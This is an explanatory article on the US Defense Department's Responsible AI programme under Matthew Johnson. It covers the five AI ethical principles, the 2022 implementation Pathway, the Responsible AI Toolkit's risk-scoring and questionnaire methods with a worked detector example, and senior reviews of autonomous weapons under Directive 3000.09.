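# Matthew Johnson and the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Strategy

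## From ethical principles to the 2022 strategy

Matthew Kuan Johnson is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who became Chief of Responsible AI at the US Department of Defense. He is also chief architect of the department's Responsible AI Toolkit, a web application that helps project teams find and manage the risks of their AI systems. Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five ethical principles, so that people can trust the systems. The department adopted these AI Ethical Principles in February 2020 and turned them into 64 assigned tasks in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) in June 2022.

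The principles cover office software as well as weapons. Maven, one of the department's best-known AI projects, began in 2017 and picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO published the figure in its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

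### Johnson's career

Johnson came to defence from moral philosophy. After a BA in cognitive science at Yale, he earned an MPhil in social psychology and a PhD in moral philosophy at Cambridge. According to Gates Cambridge, his scholarship programme, his academic work combined philosophy, psychology and theology, on subjects such as empathy, embodiment and the emotions. He wrote the lead article for a special issue of the *Journal of Positive Psychology* on joy, taught in Cambridge's philosophy and psychology departments, and was an adjunct professor at Pepperdine University. The July 2025 biography from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), where his team sits, also lists a research fellowship at Oxford and consulting for Google AI. His listed specialities by then included AI-enabled autonomy, algorithmic bias and how people and machines work together.

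Johnson's official biographies give no appointment dates, so it is hard to say when he joined the department. They also don't mention a post at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the CDAO's predecessor, so there is no documented basis for placing him there. Diane Staheli was still Chief of Responsible AI in December 2022. By 20 February 2024 Johnson was acting chief, his title on the slides for *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a joint talk with Michael Hanna, a Navy commander in naval intelligence. He was still acting chief that April, when he gave an interview for DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon's autonomous weapon reviews* (2024). The CDAO biography of July 2025 lists him as "Chief", as does *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), a keynote from that September, so his permanent appointment came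 between April 2024 and July 2025.

There is no record of Johnson leaving. The most recent biography, on the National Cryptologic Foundation's website by December 2025, still lists him as chief, now in the "Department of War", the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It also lists him as chair of a working group on AI assurance for the council of federal chief AI officers. AI assurance means the evidence and argument that a system does what it should and nothing it should not. The CDAO biography from a few months earlier lists Johnson as co-chair of that council's risk management group and the US representative on NATO's Data and AI Review Board.

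### The JAIC, the CDAO and the five principles

The department created the JAIC in June 2018 to help its many parts adopt AI. The department's first AI strategy followed eight months later, calling for "human-centered" AI and promising guiding principles. *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the next steps. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of technology experts that advises the department, drew up the principles in October 2019, and the Secretary of Defense adopted them by memorandum the following February. Congress had pushed in the same direction through a provision in its annual defence authorisation act. The memorandum also made the JAIC the lead office for putting the principles into effect.

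Johnson and Hanna reproduce all five. Stripped to what each requires, they come to this:

- Responsible: personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
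- Reliable: each system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers must build systems that do their intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

Some of these are much easier to check than others. An inspector can find out whether a system has an off switch, or whether testers tried it in the uses its makers defined. "Appropriate" judgment and "appropriate" understanding are harder to check because the principles set no threshold for either. The reliability principle requires testing only within the defined uses, and an adversary has good reason to push a system outside them.

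Alka Patel became the JAIC's first head of responsible AI in early 2020 and left in October 2021. In December 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Kathleen Hicks, established the CDAO by combining the JAIC with the Chief Data Officer's organisation, the Defense Digital Service and the Advancing Analytics Office, as the US Department of Defense (2023) told the House Oversight Committee. Hicks gave the new office its mission in February 2022, and the department closed the JAIC that year. The CDAO reported directly to Hicks, while its Responsible AI Division was at a lower level, within the office's AI assurance directorate. The CDAO confirmed Staheli as head of the division nearly nine months after Patel left, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence* (2022).

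### The May 2021 memorandum and the Pathway

Hicks issued a memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, in May 2021, after the principles and before the Pathway. In it, she reaffirmed the five principles, assigned the JAIC to coordinate policy and guidance on them, and set out six priority areas, which the department calls tenets.

The first tenet, governance, concerns structures for continuous oversight of how the department uses AI. Warfighter trust means giving operators enough familiarity with the technology to have "justified confidence" in it. Under the tenet on the product and acquisition lifecycle, teams are to consider risks from the start of a project. Requirements validation checks that a proposed system meets an operational need and that someone has addressed its risks. The last two tenets are the Responsible AI ecosystem, which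 is a shared understanding with domestic and foreign partners, and a workforce whose members know as much about AI as their duties require.

Hicks signed the 47-page Pathway in June 2022, and the department released it on 22 June. It has 64 lines of effort, the department's term for individual tasks, each filed under a tenet and assigned to particular offices. The CDAO leads the work and writes guidance, and the department's components (the military services, defence agencies and similar bodies) carry out most of the tasks. GAO notes that the components had to identify the people and resources for their share of the work themselves.

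One of the Pathway's tasks was for each component to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, and CDAO officials told GAO that this was among the first lines of effort completed. The leads had six months from the Pathway's approval to report any significant barriers to meeting the requirements, including shortcomings in infrastructure, hardware and software. They had a year to send the CDAO their exemplary AI uses, best practices, failure modes and methods of reducing risk. Both deadlines come from FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*, a trade press report from the week of the release. Line of effort 1.2.4 concerned an inventory of the department's AI, and the CDAO's staff used GameChanger, a tool on the department's Advana data platform, to collect the data for it.

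All of these tasks end in an appointment, a list or a report, and a component could finish them without changing any AI system. Another line of effort, on key performance metrics, came closer to the strategy's purpose. In an interview for CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), Staheli said the team wanted to know whether its work was having an effect, as well as track completed tasks. She planned to have a first usable suite of Responsible AI tools within a year, and the Toolkit grew from that plan.

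### Who wrote the strategy

The Pathway's formal author is the Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department coordinate on Responsible AI. Staheli called the council instrumental in setting the programme's direction. Hicks gave the document its authority by signing it. The CDAO credits Staheli with having "spearheaded" the document to publication, but she had arrived from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory only weeks before, so this must refer to the final part of a long process. Her job after publication was to lead the implementation. Jane Pinelis, who was one level above her as head of the CDAO's AI assurance directorate, gave executive guidance.

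These accounts of 2022 do not mention Johnson. His documented role was in carrying out the Pathway. The February 2024 slides describe the Responsible AI team, which he led by then, as overseeing the Pathway's execution, and DefenseScoop that spring called the Toolkit one of the strategy's major deliverables. This evidence suggests that Johnson inherited the strategy and built its best-known product. He may have helped draft the strategy, but no public evidence supports this.

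### The argument about trust

The Pathway is based on the claim that responsible development gets AI into use faster, although military organisations often treat ethics and speed as conflicting goals. Its stated goal is trust, because without trust, "warfighters and leaders will not employ AI effectively" and the public will not continue to support it.

1. Operators and commanders will not make good use of an AI system they do not trust.
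2. Testing, training and oversight give them good grounds for confidence in it.
3. People who have such grounds come to trust the system and take it up more readily.
4. So testing, training and oversight speed adoption.

The first step is an empirical claim about behaviour. It is plausible but could fail in either direction. Soldiers may use a system they distrust because a commander orders it, or rely heavily on one they have no good reason to trust. The third step is also empirical, and it holds only if people's confidence follows the evidence. A thorough test report has little effect on the confidence of an operator who never reads it, and the training is presumably meant to address this.

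Step two is partly true by definition, since good test results are much of what makes confidence justified. But whether anyone can yet produce such results for a given kind of AI is a factual question. In a keynote in September 2025, more than three years after Hicks signed the Pathway, Johnson, the official in charge of Responsible AI, listed immature testing methods and gaps in the assurance workforce among the conditions that AI assurance has to contend with. He therefore did not think the department could take step two for granted.

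Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Trust must also save more time than testing and review take, and distrust must seriously slow adoption. Slow procurement, poor data and inadequate hardware can delay a system that everybody trusts. The six-month reports on barriers could have helped show how much distrust mattered, since the topics the leads had to cover included infrastructure and hardware.

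The word "justified" raises a further difficulty. Honest testing will sometimes show that a system deserves less confidence than its users have, and the responsible response is to delay, restrict or drop it. A programme that only ever sped projects up would be suspect. The argument is more convincing when applied to the whole portfolio, because units that know the department catches bad systems may accept good ones more readily. That version is harder to test, since the benefit appears in projects other than the one reviewed.

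In the 2024 slides, Johnson makes a case for Responsible AI similar to the Pathway's. He argues that identifying and reducing risk removes barriers to adoption, and that moving too slowly against near-peer adversaries is itself a risk. He adds that operators who have assurance that developers dealt with the likely failures in advance carry a lighter mental load and can concentrate on the mission. He also names industry, the public and allies as audiences for the same assurance.

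Little data supported these claims at the time. One priority for the Toolkit, according to the slides, was to make it possible to track empirically how Responsible AI influences mission success. In the April 2024 interview, nearly two years after the department had made this link the rationale for its strategy, Johnson treated it as an open question. He spoke of "hoping to basically acquire some really good data" on how a formal requirement to show consistency with the principles affects missions, and on whether future policies should contain one.

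### Early criticism and a reply from inside

Outside analysts mostly welcomed the programme but worried about whether anyone could use it. In March 2022, three months before the Pathway, the services had the principles and the memorandum but no task list. The CNAS commentary from that month treats the department's continued attention to the subject as a good sign, and urges the JAIC to make the principles and practices "digestible, actionable, and repeatable" across the components, which they were not yet.

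Later in 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a more detailed critique. CSET called the Pathway an important step because of its clear direction, but argued that principles such as "reliable" and "governable" each combine several properties. Engineers need terms with a single meaning to write contracts and trade off one property of a system against another. At least five properties were at best implicit in the department's guidance: accuracy, robustness, explainability, interpretability and privacy.

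The gap matters for accuracy because a 1 per cent error rate has different consequences in a lethal system than in one that recommends supply shipments. Even the supply system's errors matter more in combat than at a peacetime base. Accuracy can also compete with speed of response, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two. The guidance omitted robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when circumstances change, although CSET thought it especially important for a military whose enemies will look for conditions in which its AI fails.

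CSET's remedy was for the department to adopt or adapt terms from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was then drafting. NIST had worked out its definitions in public with industry and academics. Its draft also treated trustworthiness more practically, as a matter of whether an AI system is trustworthy enough for a particular use, given particular precautions. Under CSET's proposal, the department would keep only two of its own terms, "responsible" and "traceable", which CSET considered specific to military norms. Both of those principles depend on the word "appropriate" for what they require, so the plan would have clarified the other terms but left the loosest wording unchanged.

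Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer in the CDAO's policy directorate, defended the department's approach in late 2022 in the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war. Ekelhof responded to what the piece called common misconceptions and did not name CNAS or CSET, but the answers bear on the work of both. Ekelhof wrote that the principles build on the law of war, the Constitution and the statutes that already govern the armed forces, so they are not new. Ekelhof also rejected the view that they are a set of constraints, because trust lets the department adopt AI quickly. Finally, Ekelhof argued that no single ethical review, test or commander's decision can deliver Responsible AI, because the principles guide lawyers, engineers, buyers and soldiers in their separate roles over a system's whole life.

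That last point answers the worry about usability. If the principles are guidance for many jobs, nobody should expect to apply them without further instructions, and Ekelhof granted that they need manuals, tools and other mechanisms, such as the Pathway. The point about constraints repeats the trust argument without new evidence. The reply also does little to resolve the problem of undefined terms. Spreading responsibility across a dozen professions makes a shared vocabulary more necessary, because otherwise the engineer, the lawyer and the tester will each supply their own meaning for "reliable". The department later moved some way towards CSET's position. In his slides of February 2024, Johnson presented the Toolkit's risk guidance as aligned with NIST's framework, alongside the five principles in their original wording.

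## The Responsible AI Toolkit, 2023 to 2024

The CDAO released the Toolkit to the public on 14 November 2023, about seventeen months after Hicks signed the Pathway, which had called for such tools. The Toolkit is a website with a long questionnaire, a guide to rating risks and a searchable list of software. The announcement, CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), presents the Toolkit as a voluntary process and gives transparency as the reason for releasing it publicly.

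Much of the Toolkit's content comes from older sources. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a standard on ethical system design from the engineers' association IEEE, and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department. The unit began working the AI Ethical Principles into its prototype projects in March 2020, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. The Toolkit's pages carry only CDAO's name, so it is hard to tell which parts Johnson wrote.

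### Rating risks with DAGR

A team first has to work out what could go wrong and how badly. CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* sets out the method, with two lists to organise the search for risks.

STOPES, named after a mining term for digging in layers, sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. A hacked or faulty system is a technological risk. Operational risks include legal and ethical problems and trouble between operators and machines, while sustainability factors include energy use and climate.

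DISARM sorts risks by the part of the system they come from and sets an order of work: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Data comes first because later fixes cannot make up for badly chosen or wrongly labelled images. Teams have to return to the earlier levels as the system changes.

For each risk, the team picks one of four likelihoods: very unlikely (up to about 20 per cent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (81 to 100). It also picks one of four consequences (minor, modest, major or extreme) after deciding what those words mean for its project. A grid gives the score for each combination. In the CDAO's example, a risk with extreme consequences falls from 12 to 4 when its likelihood drops from likely to very unlikely, which is consistent with numbering each scale from 1 to 4 and multiplying. The team then decides whether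 to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and scores it again. The new score is the residual risk, and the team adds up the residual scores under each STOPES heading.

DAGR leaves the pass mark to the decision maker. If a project misses it, a higher level should decide whether to field the system. The CDAO's example limits are a score below 6 for every risk, zero risk of human and environmental harm, and a total below 30 under each STOPES heading. But an extreme consequence with a 20 per cent chance scores only 4, so it passes the first limit. The second limit would catch many such cases, but hardly any combat system could meet it. The third rarely matters, because a risk that passes the first limit can score at most 4, and a team would need eight of those under one heading to reach 30. Adding up scores also penalises a careful team that lists many small risks.

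If one AI system relies on another's output, the team also estimates the strength of the dependence, *d*, as a percentage. The dependent system's adjusted total under each heading is *R₂ + d × R₁*, where *R₂* is its own total and *R₁* is the total of the system it relies on. In the CDAO's example, the first system has a social total of 7 and the second depends on it at 30 per cent, so the second gains 2.1 points of social risk. If each relies on the other, the team does the calculation in both directions. The guide does not explain how to estimate the percentage, and assessors can decide whether to count the extra points.

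The CDAO describes DAGR's questions as a prompt for thinking about risk, not as "go/no-go criteria", and the numbers are best read the same way. Some teams may never use DAGR, because the CDAO has published two undated versions of the questionnaire's second stage. *SHIELD Ideation* refers teams to DAGR, while *RAI Toolkit* refers them to a risk manual from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

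### SHIELD, gates and roles

The questionnaire is called SHIELD, after its six classes of activity. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the Toolkit's guide, names them as follows:

- Set Foundations: the team identifies the laws, policies and ethical questions that apply, along with possible harms and opportunities, and lists the issues to track.
- Hone Operationalizations: it turns these into things it can measure.
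- Improve & Innovate: it reduces the problems with tools and design changes, and looks for improvements beyond the minimum.
- Evaluate Progress: it tests the system against benchmarks.
- Log for Traceability: it checks its records and shares lessons with other projects.
- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: it watches for falling performance in use, and for new technology that could improve the system.

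The questions follow seven stages of a system's life: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment and use.

A statement of concern describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two, with its estimated likelihood and impact. It stays on the project's list from stage to stage while the team measures and works on the risk or opportunity. CDAO's *examples of statements of concern* include the risk that users will adapt a system for new purposes. CDAO suggests appointing people to monitor how others use the system and to assess each adaptation.

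The toolkit's questions link to a database of more than 70 tools, most of them open-source software. For example, a team that wants its object detector to meet the governability principle can find software that estimates the uncertainty in a model's output. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* describes the tools as illustrations and disclaims any endorsement. Teams still need the usual permission to install them.

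Some questions are labeled "GATE", meaning a team should deal with them before moving to the next stage. Teams in a hurry can filter out everything else, and by September 2025 Johnson was presenting this short list as the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit". Teams often have to define the pass marks themselves. The office planned to add benchmarks and test metrics for common uses later.

Each item also has a matrix of roles, called RASCI, that shows who does the work (responsible), who gives final approval (accountable), who helps (supporting), who must give advice beforehand (consulted) and who only needs to hear the result (informed). The matrix saves a programme manager from needing to know everything or chase experts for answers. But the CDAO also expects "teams of one" to use the Toolkit, where the same person does the work and approves it.

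### A worked example: finding vehicles over snow

Suppose a team is building a tool that marks vehicles in drone images for an analyst to check. Nine in ten of the training images show desert, but the unit that wants the tool will also fly over snowy mountains. *Out of Distribution Detection*, a post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a similar scenario in which a system trained on desert scenes starts to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets after it is moved to the snow.

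At intake, the team writes down the intended use: analysts will search daytime images, and the tool will not select targets. It also notes that a second AI system will plan drone flights from the detections. The main entries in the team's record might look like this. All numbers in the table and the rest of the example are illustrative.

| Part of the record | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Statement of concern | The detector learned mostly from desert images and may miss more than one vehicle in ten over snow. |
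| First risk rating | Likely (3) × major (3) = 9. An operational risk that starts in the data. |
| Acceptable risk | Below 6 |
| Tool | Software that flags images unlike the training data |
| Test set | 400 vehicles in snow scenes from the same model of drone and camera, at various heights and times of day, with no images from the training set |
| Condition for passing the gate | The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of vehicles found is entirely above 90 per cent, and at most 10 per cent of the tool's marks are false. |

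The wording of the concern affects the rating. Any detector will almost certainly miss at least one vehicle, so a concern about missing "a vehicle" would always rate as very likely. The team has to specify in the concern a failure rate that would matter to the mission.

The gate has two conditions because a detector can easily meet either one alone. It could find all the vehicles by marking every rock as well, or make few false marks by marking only the clearest truck. The questions in CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* prompt teams to consider which kind of error is worse for their purpose and whether their data represents the place where they will use the system.

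The detector fails its first test, finding 292 of the 400 vehicles, or 73 per cent. The team follows DISARM and starts with the data. It collects and labels snow images, then retrains the detector. It also keeps the flagging software, so that analysts know when to search an image by eye. The retrained detector passes on a fresh test set of the same size. It finds 376 vehicles, or 94 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 91 to 96, and 32 of its 408 marks, or 8 per cent, are false. If the test set had held only 40 vehicles, the detector would have failed even after finding 38 of them, or 95 per cent, because the interval would have run from about 83 to 99.

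The team now rates the concern as very unlikely, which lowers its score to 3. A rating of "unlikely" would have given a score of 6, which is over the limit. Another operational risk scores 2, so the detector's operational total is 5. The flight planner has an operational total of 6, but it depends on the detector at 40 per cent, so 40 per cent of the detector's total is added, which raises the planner's total to 8.

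The test specialist is responsible for the trial, and the programme manager is accountable for the decision to proceed. Before release, the team tests the tool on the drone's hardware and trains the analysts, both steps in CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment*. During use, the team tracks the share of images the software flags as unfamiliar. When the unit moves to a forest, that share rises from 5 to 30 per cent. The team reopens the concern and withdraws the tool from forest flights until it has tested it there. The final stage of CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* covers such changes and calls for a way to deactivate a system or roll it back.

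### The February 2024 presentation

In their slides of 20 February 2024, Johnson and Hanna explained the Toolkit's design as a response to seven problems. The department's projects vary widely, so teams can take the Toolkit apart and adapt it. Teams have to demonstrate alignment with the principles, so the Toolkit keeps records. Existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, so it is meant to be light. The work involves many kinds of specialists, so there is a role matrix, and the work continues through every phase of a project, which explains the order of the stages. Other methods assume expert knowledge, so the Toolkit also teaches its users. Research and practice are still changing, so it is a "living document".

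The Toolkit's guide advises even small teams to go through all the steps and roles, which is a lot of work for three people. A team that answers only the gate questions saves time but may never write down its most important concern.

The slides list five audiences for assurance: operators and commanders, the department itself, industry, the public and allies. For operators, assurance covers difficult ethical choices as well as failures. Companies can trust the department to be a responsible steward of their technology, and the public can trust that military AI reflects the country's values. Allies get systems and processes based on shared values, which should make joint operations easier.

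These audiences need different evidence. An analyst needs to know where the detector fails, while an ally may need test results that its own engineers can check. The public can read the Toolkit's questions online and judge the method, but projects keep their answers private, so outsiders can't judge the systems.

The slides refer to the lighter mental load for operators as reduced "cognitive load", meaning that a task takes up less of their attention and short-term memory. Assurance could reduce that load for an analyst who doubts that the detector works over snow. Developers might remove the problem, for example by retraining the detector to make fewer doubtful marks, or the analyst might worry less just because somebody has checked the detector.

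A checklist can help improve a tool if the answers lead to changes in the design. Relying on the completed form is riskier, because it lightens an analyst's load whether or not the tool works, and the analyst will catch fewer errors if it doesn't. Some safeguards add to the load, such as the flag on unfamiliar images, which the analyst has to deal with.

The CDAO did allow for this in its questions. *SHIELD Ideation* asks teams how they will measure whether their changes reduce cognitive load and "moral injuries", the lasting distress that can follow from acting against one's conscience. The other version of that stage keeps cognitive load but omits moral injuries. *SHIELD Development/Acquisition* also requires teams to consider whether they have measured operators' justified confidence. To answer properly, a team would have to compare analysts' workload and errors with and without the tool.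 There is no public evidence that the CDAO or any project has made such a comparison.

### A voluntary form that teams fill in themselves

The CDAO acknowledges in the guide that the Toolkit has no legal or policy authority. Teams can ignore it, and those on late or troubled projects have the most reason to. Yet the CDAO promises in *Responsible AI* that it does "not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles. A voluntary questionnaire cannot guarantee that, so the promise depends on other reviews.

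The CDAO says teams benefit from using the toolkit. The records help with legal reviews and authorisation to operate, and they let a team quickly show due diligence if its project comes under scrutiny. Teams can also use them in weapon reviews under Directive 3000.09, which do require plans for consistency with the principles. These benefits give a team that expects a review a good reason to use the toolkit, but they are a weak reason for a small group building a tool for its own use. Wanting to show due diligence also motivates teams to keep records more than to fix problems.

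Self-assessment is a more serious weakness. The people who want to field a system decide what counts as a major consequence, estimate the likelihoods and often set the pass mark. The CDAO defends this by saying that projects have the expertise to know what is appropriate, and a central office could hardly set thresholds for hundreds of different uses. But the team in the example could have met the first condition at the first attempt by setting the pass mark for its desert-trained detector at 65 per cent instead of 90. The role matrix separates the person who does the work from the person who approves it, but both may belong to the same project.

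Someone outside the project could provide a check. Johnson and Hanna's slides include tools for evaluating progress and a dashboard for senior leaders, both still in development in February 2024. Drew Brooks, the lead scientist for Responsible AI tools, said in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* that they were still in development that August. Brooks also called the Toolkit a "minimum viable product", a basic first version, as the office had at its release. So for most of its first year, the Toolkit lacked the parts meant to let senior leaders follow progress across projects.

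Readers can also learn little about a system's safety from a completed form without the evidence behind it. One question in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is whether the team has tested its system against adversarial attack. A team could truthfully answer yes after an afternoon of testing or after three months. In his 2025 keynote, Johnson described the Toolkit as a way to document an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is fit for its use, with evidence for each step. An assurance case is more useful than a completed checklist because a sceptical reader can challenge a weak step, but the project still needs such a reader.

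### Evidence of use and results

There are no public figures on how many projects have used the Toolkit or finished the assessment, or on whether their systems failed less often than others. The presentations of February 2024, August 2024 and September 2025 include none, although Johnson had made it a priority to track the effect on missions.

Robinson and Hanna (2023) used SHIELD in a training workshop. Groups spent 15 minutes considering the possible societal, political, economic or sustainability issues of an AI system, then worked through the fourth section of SHIELD. People can practise with the material this way, but the exercise did not measure its effect on a real project.

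GAO's survey for its October 2026 report is the closest available to outside evidence. It covered one AI use in each of ten components, and its results do not generalise to the whole department. Four respondents told GAO that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three were unsure whether anyone would carry out the last of the SHIELD activities, continuous monitoring, on the system's outputs. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Johnson and Hanna had listed versions for classified networks among their planned work in February 2024.

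These answers concern Responsible AI in general, so they cannot show whether the Toolkit works for the teams that use it. To find out, the CDAO could compare failures after release in projects that used the Toolkit with those in similar projects that did not. Teams that volunteer for extra assessment are probably more careful to begin with, so the CDAO would have to account for that difference.

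## Autonomous weapon reviews and work with allies, 2023 to 2024

The Toolkit is voluntary, but teams that build autonomous weapons with AI must show senior officials how they will follow the AI Ethical Principles. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from November 2012. Hicks approved an update, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

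### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that homes in on a tank a soldier has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

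The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw when targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If each drone then searches for a tank nearby, it is no longer clear that an operator chose the target. The distinction matters because semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior approval.

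Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the update, Paul Scharre (2023) writes that this wording has not changed since 2012 and has been central to the US position in United Nations talks. Scharre, now at CNAS, led the group that drafted the original directive.

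The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. Department policy contained no such rule for lethal force, and the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in it, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Even a four-star general, Mike Murray, thought in 2021 that the policy had such a rule. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon. The weapon must then finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre takes it to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that roam without limits of time or place.

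Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. According to Just Security, American diplomats had defended the vagueness at the United Nations in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship from a salvo of missiles has seconds to act and a drone operator watching a road may have an hour. But if the standard changes with the situation, a lot depends on who applies it, which for new autonomous weapons without an exemption is a small group of senior officials.

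### The two senior reviews

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development, the stage that follows early work on the technology. A second review takes place before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operations, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Laboratory work and field experiments need no approval, as Michael Horowitz, the department's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023.

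At the first review, the officials mostly look at designs and plans. They verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also look for a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the team must have test results from realistic conditions, including the enemy's likely countermeasures. It also needs adequate training for operators, controls they can readily understand and a finished legal review. The team must also have shown that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

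Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that target equipment. Supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with crews, against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they target equipment and not people. The 2023 update added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" does "a ton of work" in the new exemption. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them with people inside, though the weapon had never had a senior review. Scharre noted that the new exemption isn't limited to defence against sudden or massed attacks.

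The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. A team needs a new approval if it changes the algorithms, mission, targets or intended environment so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. For example, moving a weapon designed only for deserts to snowy mountains could require a new approval.

Outside experts thought the update made the process clearer without making it much stricter. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant as a green light for project managers, who would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained that it was "not a policy of self-restraint." The update gave teams a flowchart and an advisory working group, but it did not ban any weapons.

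### The sixth requirement

Each review has seven requirements, and the sixth is about Responsible AI. If a weapon incorporates AI, the officials must verify before development that "plans are in place to ensure consistency" with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway. Before fielding, they must verify that the AI's deployment and use will be consistent with both. The 2012 directive predated the principles, and Scharre writes that until the update it was unclear how the two related.

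Much of this overlaps with the other six requirements. Realistic tests provide evidence of reliability, and clear procedures for switching a weapon off help to make it governable. Equity is the principle with the least obvious counterpart elsewhere on the list. In a weapon, minimising bias might mean checking whether a detector mistakes civilians for fighters more often in one region than in another.

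The directive requires the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering to work out "concrete, testable requirements" that reviewers can use to judge whether a weapon is consistent with the principles, which suggests that they had no adequate set in January 2023. The CDAO also has a seat on the working group that supports the reviews.

### Johnson's toolkit for the reviews

By April 2024, Johnson's team was building a version of the Toolkit to help with these reviews. "Obviously, the 3000.09 process is not optional," he told DefenseScoop, but he wanted to help teams show that they met the requirements. He called it a "voluntary, optional resource" and stressed that it was not the official toolkit for the directive. It was one of several versions in progress for different users, such as acquisition staff. Some versions would have to stay at higher classification levels, and Johnson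 confirmed that these would probably include the one for weapon reviews.

It was to work much like the public Toolkit, and a team's answers would be "rolled up into a package" for either of the two reviews. The package could cover the sixth requirement alone or all seven, and Johnson wanted to cut as many redundant answers as possible. For example, one test report on how often a drone mistakes trucks for tanks could support a team's answers on testing, on risks to non-targets and on the reliability principle. That would save work, but reviewers would still have to check that the report supports each answer, because a test in clear weather is weak evidence of how the drone would perform against an enemy who uses smoke.

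Johnson also saw the reviews as a trial. He described the directive as the first policy with a review process that requires teams to demonstrate consistency with the principles. He wanted to use the reviews to gather data on whether such a requirement helps missions and belongs in other policies. He also hoped to learn what difference the Toolkit makes when teams use it to meet the requirement, so that his team could refine the Toolkit.

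The Toolkit's effect would be easier to study than the requirement's, because some teams would use the Toolkit and others would not. The requirement applies to every reviewed weapon that uses AI, so there is no comparison group. Earlier weapons are little help because, as of March 2019, the department had not required a senior review of any weapon. A weapon can also take years to get from its first review to a mission. The department does not appear to have published any results from the trial.

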